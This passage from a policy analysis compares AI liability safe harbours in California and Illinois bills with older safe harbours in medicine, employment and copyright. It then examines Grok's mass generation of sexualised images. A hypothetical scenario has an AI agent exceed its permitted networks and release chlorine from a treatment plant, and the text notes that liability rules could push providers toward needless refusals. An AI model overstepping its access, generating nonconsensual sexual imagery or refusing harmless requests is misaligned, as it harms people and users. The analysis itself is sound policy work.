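In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls immunity in exchange for outside audits a "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits a "stick". A lawsuit can begin only after someone has been hurt. In principle, a company that no longer fears lawsuits can tell an auditor about its problems, and the auditor can make it fix them before anyone is hurt.

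Supporters of SB 813 added that private experts could revise their standards faster than a legislature or agency. Fathom compared these experts to the private board that writes American accounting standards. A jury, by contrast, might have to judge a model's safeguards years later, with help only from experts paid by the two sides. Several certifiers could also specialise, perhaps one in testing medical chatbots and another in testing agents, and competition would give them a reason to find cheaper and better tests.

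Certifiers might compete by being lenient, as the Judiciary Committee warned. Suppose two certifiers each charge $2 million. The strict one has a 30% chance of finding a problem that delays a release, and the lenient one has a 10% chance. If a delay costs the company $50 million, its expected loss from delay is $15 million with the strict certifier and $5 million with the lenient one. The $10 million difference is five times the fee, so the company has a much stronger reason to seek leniency than a low fee.

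Under the original SB 813, the attorney general could end a certifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm. This threat would deter careless certification fairly well for self-driving cars, because accidents would soon follow, but it would work badly for catastrophes, which are much rarer. Even if leniency doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the certifier could expect to operate for centuries before a disaster led to the loss of its approval.

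Legislators can reduce a verifier's incentive to be lenient with the company that pays it. California's final law lets a verifier charge the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company can still hire a different verifier the next year. Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less dependent on any one developer. The state could also assign a verifier to each company.

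This would work only if there were enough certifiers. Fathom told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of bodies could qualify, and that it was one of them. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also urged caution about who would do the certifying. In a letter about AB 1405, four industry groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". With so few certifiers, companies would gain little from competition, and the state might hesitate to remove a bad one if no other could take over its work.

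A certificate can also become outdated. If a provider updates its model every six weeks, a certificate that lasts a year will cover about eight updates that the certifier may never have examined. A model can become more dangerous even without an update, for example when users discover a new way around its safeguards. The March 2025 bill required each certifier to say which changes called for a new certificate, and to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements. But a coalition of advocacy groups pointed out that a developer would have kept its protection while the certifier was withdrawing the certificate. A certificate that lapsed automatically after a major update or an unreported incident would reduce this problem.

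The Consumer Attorneys of California made a more basic objection. If a certifier's standards are good, a company can already cite them in court as evidence that it took reasonable care, and will often win. A shield mainly changes the result when a jury would have found the company careless despite its certificate, and those are the cases in which the certifier is most likely to have missed something.

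This argument is strong, but it leaves out the cost of reaching a verdict. A careful company may spend millions of dollars defending itself in a case that a shield could end early. The argument also leaves open why companies would volunteer for a demanding assessment that brings no legal benefit. The Judiciary Committee thought that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough. Legislators could instead make the assessment compulsory, as Illinois did with its audits, so that companies wouldn't need the incentive of immunity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for blocking the release of models that do badly.

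### One disaster under both bills

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to look for security weaknesses in its office network. The agent, acting on its own, breaks into the control system of a treatment plant and opens a valve, and chlorine gas drifts over a nearby town. Twelve people die and 118 are seriously injured. The victims' losses total $260 million.

The provider trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and an approved private body has assessed and certified it. In its safety protocol, the provider promised to test for sabotage before release and to check the agent's activity weekly afterwards. It ran the tests and published the results, but a month after release it cancelled the weekly checks to save money. In a worse version, an engineer had also warned managers that the agent had twice left the networks it was supposed to stay in, and they ignored her.

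| Bill | The provider cancelled the checks | Managers also ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Families can sue only the water company | Families can probably sue both |
| California SB 813, March 2025 | The certificate defeats claims against both companies | The same, because recklessness is not intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Families can sue both, but need evidence that the provider was careless | The warning is strong evidence |
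| California SB 813 as signed | Families can sue both, and the assessment may help the provider | The warning probably outweighs the assessment |

The disaster is a critical harm under SB 3444, because more than 100 people died or suffered serious injuries and a person who deliberately broke into the control system would have committed a crime. The provider keeps its immunity despite cancelling the checks, because it followed the protocol until release. If the water company was careless but has only $50 million in insurance and few other assets, the families will recover about 19% of their losses. The engineer's warning could make the provider reckless and therefore liable, but if the provider had signed the EU Code, it could argue that section 10(b) excused even recklessness.

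The March 2025 version of SB 813 requires an outsider to examine the model, which SB 3444 does not, but it gives the provider more protection afterwards. The families recover nothing from either company, even with the engineer's warning. Their best hope is that the certifier had found the missing checks and withdrawn the certificate before the accident. In that case the water company would also lose its defence, even if it did not know that the provider had promised to check the agent's activity.

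## Older safe harbours and their results

No AI company is known to have used any of these protections in court, so the best evidence on how they might work comes from other fields. American law has protected doctors who followed clinical guidelines, employers with procedures against harassment, and internet companies that acted against copyright infringement. Researchers have measured some of the results of these three older protections, which predate the cybersecurity safe harbours in Ohio and Texas.

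### Maine's guidelines for doctors

In 1990 Maine's legislature set up a pilot programme that gave doctors an affirmative defence to malpractice claims if they had followed an approved guideline. It covered anaesthesia, radiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Committees made up mostly of doctors chose about twenty guidelines, largely from national medical associations, and the state licensing board adopted them as regulations. Doctors could choose whether to take part.

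One guideline covered neck X-rays after car accidents. Emergency doctors often ordered a full set for anyone who arrived strapped to a board, because they feared a lawsuit over a missed fracture. Research had shown that a conscious patient with no neck pain and no neurological signs almost never has a neck fracture. A doctor who followed the guideline could skip the X-rays for such patients and still have a defence if something went wrong. Patients could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence unless the doctor had raised the guideline first, which was probably the main reason plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the law.

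Maine extended the trial from five years to eight and then let it expire. No doctor used the defence in court in those eight years. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016) mentions one claim in the first five years in which a doctor invoked a guideline, but the claim may not have got past the panel that screens such claims before trial.

The guidelines covered too little of what doctors do. Mello and Kachalia give an estimate of 3–4% of medical practice in the state. More than 400 doctors took part. If each faced a claim every ten years, together they would have faced about 40 a year, only one or two of which would have concerned a guideline. Defence lawyers also worried that jurors would think less of a doctor who pointed to a checklist than of one who explained her judgement, and they did not want to be the first to test the statute on appeal.

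An AI safe harbour with similarly precise conditions could have the same problem. A rule that a chatbot must ask about medication before recommending a fast is easy to check, but legislators would need a great many such rules to cover the ways a chatbot can injure someone. The comparison with medicine is inexact because a provider can apply one control to every conversation, so the same defence might help it in hundreds of lawsuits over the same fault.

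A federal evaluation used medical records and surveys to compare obstetric care in Maine during the trial with care in Maine in earlier years and in Vermont and New Hampshire. Caesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but fell by as much or more in the comparison groups. Doctors in all groups became better at following guidelines on fetal distress, and participants improved significantly more than the others. Participants were also better at documenting that they had followed the guidelines. Because the evaluation relied partly on medical records, some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better note-taking.

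Only one in five doctors reported changing their practice because of the trial, and many said they were already following the guidelines. About 38% thought the trial had reduced their malpractice risk. GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995) concluded that the data were insufficient to assess defensive medicine more generally, partly because the state's main insurer kept its claims in six incompatible systems.

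Florida tried something similar for caesarean sections from 1994 to 1998. Only 20% of obstetricians joined, and by January 1998 the evaluators knew of no case in which a doctor had used the defence.

### What a safe harbour would have changed in Oregon

Because so few doctors used these defences, researchers tried to estimate their effects from past claims. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) examined malpractice claims in Oregon from 2002 to 2009, when the state had no safe harbour. Doctors reviewed the files to decide whether a guideline applied, whether the defendant had followed it, and whether a safe harbour would have changed the result.

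The study's abstract gives results for 266 reviewed claims, while Mello and Kachalia use a wider sample of 907. The table shows both percentages, using counts from Flansbaum's *Are safe harbors the answer to medical malpractice?* (2015) and Ubel (2014).

| Finding | Claims | Share of 266 | Share of 907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guideline applied | 133 | 50% | 15% |
| The doctor had followed it | 68 | 26% | 7% |
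| A safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour | 3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| The patient might have won if she could also have used the guideline | 14 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Following the guideline might have prevented the injury | 41 | 15% | 4.5% |

The safe harbour would have made so little difference partly because most claims concerned something no guideline covered. In addition, doctors who had followed a guideline generally won anyway, as Mello, Kachalia and Studdert (2017) point out in *Medical Liability*. This supports the Consumer Attorneys of California's argument against SB 813, that a company with good evidence of care does not need a safe harbour. But the argument may be weaker for AI. Doctors testifying in a malpractice case can often agree on normal practice, whereas experts on chatbots have much less established practice to refer to, so a careful AI company would have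 more reason to fear an unpredictable jury.

The possible effect on injuries was much larger. Doctors had departed from the guideline in 65 of the 133 claims, and in 41 of those (63%), the reviewers thought that following it could have prevented the injury. In one, a patient at high risk of blood clots did not receive preventive medication. But in 6 of the 68 claims where the doctor had complied, following the guideline might have contributed to the injury, and a safe harbour would have protected those doctors too.

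These figures show what better compliance might achieve, but they don't measure how much a safe harbour would improve compliance. The modest changes in Maine suggest that legislators shouldn't expect a safe harbour to prevent most of the 41 injuries. The reviewers knew that each patient had claimed to be injured, which may have made them too confident that the injury was preventable. And a study of claims that patients brought cannot show how many lawsuits a safe harbour would have discouraged.

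AHRQ's *Improving Communication*, a summary by the federal agency that funded the project, estimates that a safe harbour would probably save only 5% of Oregon's annual malpractice costs. It also says a safe harbour would be ineffective without guidelines for the situations that cause many injuries and claims. AI legislators face the same difficulty with fewer guidelines to choose from, since medicine already had thousands.

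### Employers with anti-harassment procedures

In June 1998 the US Supreme Court created a defence for employers when a supervisor harasses an employee. It did so in two cases decided on the same day, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer is normally liable for such harassment. If the supervisor did not fire, demote or similarly punish the employee, however, the employer can avoid liability by proving two things:

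- It took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
- The employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

Beth Ann Faragher was a city lifeguard whose supervisors had touched her and made crude remarks. The city had a written policy against harassment but had never distributed it to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained. The Court held that the city could not show reasonable care. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman, knew about her employer's policy but had not complained, so the Court gave the employer a chance to prove the defence.

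The justices in *Faragher* looked at how a policy worked in practice. In *When organizations rule*, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman and her colleagues found that other judges often did not. They examined 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the presence of grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without checking whether they worked. The researchers argue that these measures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and later in court.

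In *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) measured the consequences using a representative sample of rulings from the same 35 years. When judges relied uncritically on the existence of procedures, employers were much more likely to win. The study could not show how a more sceptical judge would have ruled, so some of those employers may have deserved to win. Nearly all the rulings also predate the 1998 defence, so the study shows a habit judges already had, not the effect of *Faragher* and *Ellerth*.

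The procedures' effect on harassment is hard to measure because a better procedure can lead to more complaints. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the subject, summarises her view that companies adopt practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used the number of women managers as an indirect measure. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so this number should rise after a company introduces a programme that works. Across 805 companies and 32 years, it fell after companies introduced grievance procedures or training for all employees, and rose after they introduced training that taught managers to notice trouble and intervene.

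A company may introduce a grievance procedure because it already has a harassment problem, and the number of women managers depends on many other things. Still, the Supreme Court's defence rewards companies for having grievance procedures, and this evidence gives no reason to think that the procedures reduced harassment.

Judges may be even more inclined to trust a procedure in AI cases, since few of them could assess a model's safety tests. But a provider can test a chatbot thousands of times and count the failures, whereas an employer cannot test its supervisors this way. Judges can therefore ask for better evidence that an AI control works than was ever available in harassment cases.

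The second part of the defence would work poorly for chatbots. An employee usually knows that her supervisor has mistreated her and can report it, but the dieting app's user had no reason to complain about the fasting plan until she collapsed.

### Section 512 and the thirteen notices

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, protects some online services from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. It covers services that transmit data, temporarily store copies, host users' files or help people find material. Every service must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, tell its users about the policy and "reasonably" implement it. It must also accommodate standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify their works.

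A host must also register an agent to receive complaints, and it must remove material promptly after a valid notice or once it learns of obvious infringement. It loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, but it does not have to search for infringement. A company that only transmits data, such as an internet provider, has no files to remove, so its main duty is to have the policy on repeat infringers.

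Cox Communications, an American internet provider, had such a policy, but the music company BMG argued in *BMG v. Cox* that Cox did not follow it. Cox's system counted the complaints it received about each customer, did nothing after the first, and sent warning emails after the second to seventh. After the eighth and ninth, the customer had to click to acknowledge a warning before getting back online. The next three led to suspensions that ended when the customer spoke to a technician. Cox considered termination only after the thirteenth, and it was not automatic. The count reset after six months.

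Cox's internal emails showed that its practice was worse than its policy. Until September 2012, managers told staff to reactivate terminated customers soon afterwards and restart their count from zero. According to one email, this would let Cox collect a few more weeks of payments. Cox then stopped reactivating customers, but it nearly stopped terminating them too. Over the next 26 months it sent 711,000 warnings and suspended 22,000 accounts, but terminated only 21. Of those 21 customers, 17 had also paid late or used too much bandwidth. Cox automatically deleted all notices from BMG's agent, objecting to the settlement offers they contained.

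The trial judge ruled before trial that Cox had lost the safe harbour, and a jury awarded BMG $25 million in 2015. In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed that Cox had lost the safe harbour, because Cox had not carried out its policy consistently or meaningfully. The court rejected Cox's argument that a "repeat infringer" meant only someone a court had already found liable. But it ordered a new trial on liability, because the instructions had allowed the jury to find against Cox if Cox merely should have known about the infringement. The parties settled.

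Cox's failure happened entirely while its service was running, a stage at which Illinois SB 3444 would not require a developer to follow its protocol. The DMCA's condition is also more flexible than Utah's chatbot defence, because a court can forgive an isolated mistake but reject a policy that the provider does not carry out.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

Other music companies, led by Sony, sued Cox and won a $1 billion verdict in 2019. An appeals court ordered a new decision on damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement now requires intent. A plaintiff can show intent only if the company encouraged the infringement or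 offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers the company knows are infringing is not enough.

The ruling left the earlier decision about repeat-infringer policies intact. A company that behaved as Cox did would still fail the DMCA's conditions, but it would probably no longer need the safe harbour against this kind of claim. Sony had argued that this would make the safe harbour pointless. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court considered the argument irrelevant because the DMCA only creates defences and does not determine who is liable.

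Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. In her view, quoted in Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, it would "eviscerate" the safe harbour because internet providers could ignore infringement without liability. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most companies to keep following the DMCA's conditions for extra protection. That seems likely for hosts, which still face other kinds of copyright claim and already have the necessary systems. It is less certain for internet providers, which lose a paying customer each time they terminate an account.

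A safe harbour therefore encourages good controls only if companies risk liability without it. If American courts decided that chatbot providers owed users little duty of care, few companies would use an optional safe harbour for documented testing, however well legislators wrote its conditions.

### Removing lawful material

The DMCA can also encourage hosts to remove lawful material. A host that ignores a valid notice risks losing its protection, while one that removes a lawful video in good faith usually faces no liability to the person who posted it. That person can send a counter-notice, and the host must then restore the video 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant sues. Many people don't know about this procedure or are afraid to use it.

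*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4.2% targeted material that clearly did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would amount to about 4.5 million requests across the full set. Another 28% or so were of doubtful validity for other reasons, such as that the use might have been lawful. The study did not measure how many faulty requests led to wrongful removals, and Google may have rejected some of them. It also provides little evidence about small hosts, which receive far fewer requests and may have nobody to assess them.

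AI providers could respond to a safe harbour in a similar way. If a provider could lose its protection by giving one dangerous answer about fasting, but not by refusing a thousand harmless questions, it would have good reason to refuse any question that mentioned skipping a meal. A law could limit this by requiring providers to measure wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers.

### A tiered "AI harbour" for copyright

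Section 512 was not designed for software that creates new material. Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, give three reasons why it fits generative AI badly. First, several companies may share responsibility for one output. Second, the provider's system helps create the output rather than merely storing a user's file. Third, an output may reach one user privately, so the copyright owner never sees it and cannot ask a host to remove it. Even if the owner found it, deleting that copy would not stop the model from producing another.

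EU law has a similar gap. Feng explains in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that the Digital Services Act's exemption for hosts does not directly cover generative AI, because it applies to information that users provide, which does not include a model's output.

Lin and Guan would replace the single set of conditions with duties for each role in the supply chain. The last column of the table applies these duties to a chatbot that prints the full lyrics of a song.

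| Role | Duties in exchange for immunity | Effect on the lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Disclose where the data came from | The songwriter can find out whether her work was in the training data |
| Model developer | Select training data carefully, reduce memorisation and watermark outputs | The model is less likely to repeat the song word for word |
| Deployer | Filter outputs, handle complaints and act against repeat infringers | The app blocks the lyrics after the songwriter complains |

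A new "AI Division" in the US Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards written with industry. The tiers of duty depend on what a company controls rather than on compute, revenue or number of users, so a start-up and a large company in the same role would owe the same kinds of duty. OpenAI, as both developer and deployer, would owe at least two sets of duties.

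The audits are the most useful addition. No regulator checks repeat-infringer policies under the DMCA, so BMG had to sue Cox before anyone outside the company saw how its policy worked. But the proposal is untested, and the Copyright Office would have to decide difficult technical questions, such as how much memorisation is acceptable in a model.

Feng, writing about German law, divides the duties differently. He would generally require the company running an AI system to act once it receives notice of a specific infringement, and to actively monitor riskier uses. Companies that supply models to other businesses or release them as open source would not have to filter outputs. This exemption makes sense because suppliers may never see the outputs. But only the supplier can change how the model was trained, so Lin and Guan are right to give it duties of its own.

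### Written policy and actual practice

The three fields differ in what a defendant has to prove. A doctor in Maine had to show that she had followed the guideline with the patient who was suing her, so her hospital's policy manual would not have been enough. This made it hard to qualify through paperwork alone, but it also helps explain why the defence covered so few claims. Employers and internet providers could rely on general procedures, which apply to many more cases but are much easier to adopt without changing what they do.

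Boca Raton and Cox both lost their protection because the plaintiffs could show what each had done with its policy after writing it. Boca Raton's lifeguards had never received the policy, and Cox had terminated 21 of the thousands of customers it had suspended. Judges could see the significance of that number without understanding network engineering. In the rulings Edelman and her colleagues studied, judges often accepted a procedure without asking for such evidence, although the law did not require them to do so.

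It also matters when a provider can invoke a safe harbour. BMG obtained Cox's emails because the lawsuit lasted long enough for BMG to demand internal records. If Cox could have ended the case at the start by producing its written policy, it would probably have won, and the managers' instructions to reactivate customers might never have become public.

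## Sexualised images made with Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. No AI safe harbour applied, but the episode shows which kinds of tier would have covered such a service and how much outsiders can learn about a provider's controls without seeing its internal records.

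The company xAI made Grok and owned X. It has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

### Nine days of images

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content since August 2025, according to TechSpot. In December it gave all users tools to generate and edit images. Grok also had a public account on X. Anyone could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result where the person in the photo and everyone else could see it.

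Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

The reporters used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which implies a total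 of about three million. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies a total of about 23,000, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

The Center's total is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither method could establish whether the people shown had consented, so the totals are not counts of unlawful images. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

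### What xAI changed

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post is weak evidence of what the company knew, because the chatbot may have written it without any employee being involved.

On 8 January, X limited image creation through the account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. Payment details make users easier to trace, which may deter some, but the limit did not stop subscribers from altering women's photos. Virginia's attorney general later said that it "simply made that generation profitable".

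About a week later, X stopped everyone from asking the account for images of real people in revealing clothes. The limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private, as Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January.

Removing existing images also took time. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. The company says it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics".

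### Where the investigations and lawsuits stand

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X has published three of the yearly risk reports required by the act, and that none of them assesses Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system.

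In January, the British media regulator Ofcom began investigating X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. It can fine the company up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher (Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). Ofcom does not appear to have decided that case. In October, it warned X about hate and terrorist content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

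India also began an investigation in January, and no result appears to be public. The threat of losing India's conditional safe harbour may have little effect here, because Grok made these images itself. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI subsidiary on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. Several people have also sued, alleging that Grok made naked images from their childhood photos, according to Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026). In a filing before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460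 million. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but that duty began only in May 2026.

In January, X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July over child sexual abuse material he had allegedly made with Grok. xAI has brought at least two similar cases. The people who asked for these images are certainly responsible for them, but xAI may be responsible too, since it could have blocked the same request for every user at once.

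### Which trigger would have caught Grok

| Trigger | Did the service pass it by late December 2025? | Would the usual duties have covered the images? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably, for the main language model; unclear for the image tools | Mostly not, because the duties concern catastrophes |
| Revenue | Probably, counting X's revenue | Mostly not, for the same reason |
| Number of users | Yes, through X | Yes, if X had to assess Grok |
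| Link to a social network | Yes | Only for images on the network |
| Kind of feature | Yes, from the day of release | Yes, depending on how the law defines the images |

A threshold based on training compute would have covered xAI only because the company also happens to train large language models. An image tool needs far less computing. Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download in 2022, took roughly 5 × 10^22 operations to train, about 1/2,000 of California's threshold.

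X's user numbers put it in the DSA's top tier years before the incident, but the weakness was in deciding what belonged to the service. A regulator could not have spotted the surge from user numbers, because Grok's output rose fourteenfold in days while the DSA relies on six-month averages. The act's duty to assess a risky new feature before launch fits this case much better than its yearly report. It is not publicly known whether X carried out such an assessment for the December editing tools.

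Grok's link to a social network explains much of the scale, because people made the images in public, where others could see and copy the idea. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave this link some legal weight in July 2026. Under it, the Commission supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, with the platform's DSA risk assessment as the starting point. But a tier based on the link alone would have missed Grok's separate app and website.

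The same regulation contains the ban on "nudification" tools that took effect on 2 December. The ban depends on the kind of feature and has no size threshold. It prohibits companies from offering AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems not intended for this purpose if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

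If the ban had applied in January, it would have covered Grok's tools from the first day, provided their safeguards were inadequate. But the rule on intimate images covers only those showing exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would exclude many of the bikini pictures in the Center's count. A broader rule against sexualising someone's photo would protect more people but be harder to apply, because a clothing shop's virtual fitting room may also show a customer in swimwear.

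### Why a catastrophic-risk tier misses this harm

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the second day of the surge. xAI was probably a large frontier developer subject to all of the law's duties, but those duties barely applied to the images. SB 53 counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, whereas the main harms here were humiliation, fear and loss of privacy. Even if a court valued the harm from each of 1.8 million images at $1,000, the $1.8 billion total would not be property damage.

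As with dangerous dieting advice, the harm came one request at a time, so no single incident was large enough to fall under the law. Even counted together, the images would not fall under it, because they did not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

Under the EU's broader definition of systemic risk, a regulator could argue that millions of degrading images harm fundamental rights at scale. But much smaller models can also alter photographs, so the risk is hardly specific to the most capable models, and the argument weakens as widely available tools improve.

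### What a defence would have required

Recital 12 of the EU regulation gives examples of the controls a provider would need, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. If a defence had used this standard in January, xAI would have needed the following kinds of records.

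| Control | What is publicly known or alleged | What only internal records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | X's yearly reports did not assess Grok | Whether xAI assessed the editing tools separately |
| Instructions to the model | Virginia alleges that the published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content | Who approved them, and what other filters were running |
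| Testing | Virginia alleges that xAI left out safeguards most major developers used | Test results, and whether they changed the release |
| Staff | The safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 | Who else worked on image safety |
| Correction after release | X first limited the feature eight days after the surge began | When staff noticed, and what they proposed |

Vergnolle takes the figure for the safety team from a Washington Post report on internal documents. It looks very low for a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, but X also had moderators and automated systems. A model's written instructions are also only one layer of protection. The public record therefore raises serious doubts about xAI's controls but doesn't prove that it had no other controls. Under an affirmative defence, xAI would have had to resolve those doubts with its own records,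 whereas under a presumption of reasonable care, the women in the images would have had to obtain those records and use them against the company.

A defence that rewarded a provider simply for following its own policy could have rewarded xAI for a bad one. If xAI's internal policy matched the published instructions as Virginia describes them, a model that assumed good intent and allowed most sexual requests would have complied with it. Good records would then prove that the company had carefully carried out a bad decision. Virginia makes a similar point in its lawsuit, calling weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature".

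NIST's Generative AI Profile covers abusive sexual images, but it would not have prevented this because it lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate. Still, a court has a better benchmark for this kind of feature than for medical advice. If Virginia is right that most major developers had designed their products to refuse such requests, xAI could hardly argue that nobody knew what a sensible company would do.

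### The same feature in a small app

Suppose a four-person firm offers the same editing feature in an app with 40,000 monthly users. The firm uses an image model that anyone can download, has revenue of €600,000 a year and runs no social network. It would meet only one trigger in the first table, the kind of feature it offers. Yet if each user made five sexualised images a month, the app would produce 200,000 a month.

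The firm should have the same basic duty as xAI not to release the feature without a working safeguard, because a woman whose photo is altered is harmed just as much whichever company's tool is used. Its paperwork could be much lighter, since a regulator could use a short record of its tests and complaints to learn most of what a yearly outside audit would show.

The EU caps fines for small firms at the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so this firm could pay at most €42,000, possibly less than the feature earns. Cutting off its access to customers would probably have more effect. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites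 were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*).

The developer of the open model should usually bear less responsibility than the app firm. It could have cleaned the training data and tested the model before release, but it cannot switch off other people's copies. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that open-source providers should not be liable for misuse by others if they took appropriate precautions and did not explicitly make such images easy to create. Recital 12 partly reflects this concern by making the method of release a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable. A developer that trained its model specifically to undress people should not benefit from this reduced responsibility.

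### A tested filter that users got past

Suppose xAI had tested a filter with 10,000 requests before release, including determined attempts to defeat it, and only two had produced sexualised images. At that rate, 1.8 million requests would produce about 360 such images. The real number could be much higher, because people who find a weakness tell others, and the filter may then fail nearly every time for anyone who knows about it. The test log would be evidence that xAI had taken care before release, but not that the filter still worked a week later.

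In this version, xAI should not face a fine for the first failures, and a negligence claim over them should normally fail. It had looked for the danger, measured it and reduced it, so punishing it like a company that had done none of this would give providers less reason to test. Accurate records would also help xAI defend against a claim like Virginia's, provided it had not told the public its filter was perfect.

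The protection should depend on how quickly xAI acted after learning of the weakness. If it learned on 2 January and corrected the weakness the next day, it should keep its defence. If it left the feature running unchanged until 20 January, it should be liable for images made after a reasonable time to act had passed, perhaps a day or two for a feature it could simply switch off. The complaints log would be better evidence than the original test results of when that time began.

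A woman shown in one of the 360 images would have suffered the same injury no matter how good the filter was. The defence should therefore still allow her to have the image removed and to sue the person who requested it. She may not know who that person is, but requiring the provider to keep account records and disclose them under a court order would give her a realistic chance of suing them.

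## What should set a provider's tier

xAI was probably in California's top tier, and X was in the EU's top tier for platforms, but the duties that came with those tiers did little about Grok's images. A trigger works only if it predicts the harm that the duties are meant to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, therefore recommends that lawmakers first decide what a law is for and then choose a threshold that fits. It adds three practical questions: how early anyone can measure the quantity, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

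| Trigger | Harm it predicts best | Ease of measurement | How a provider could game it | Whom it wrongly covers or misses |
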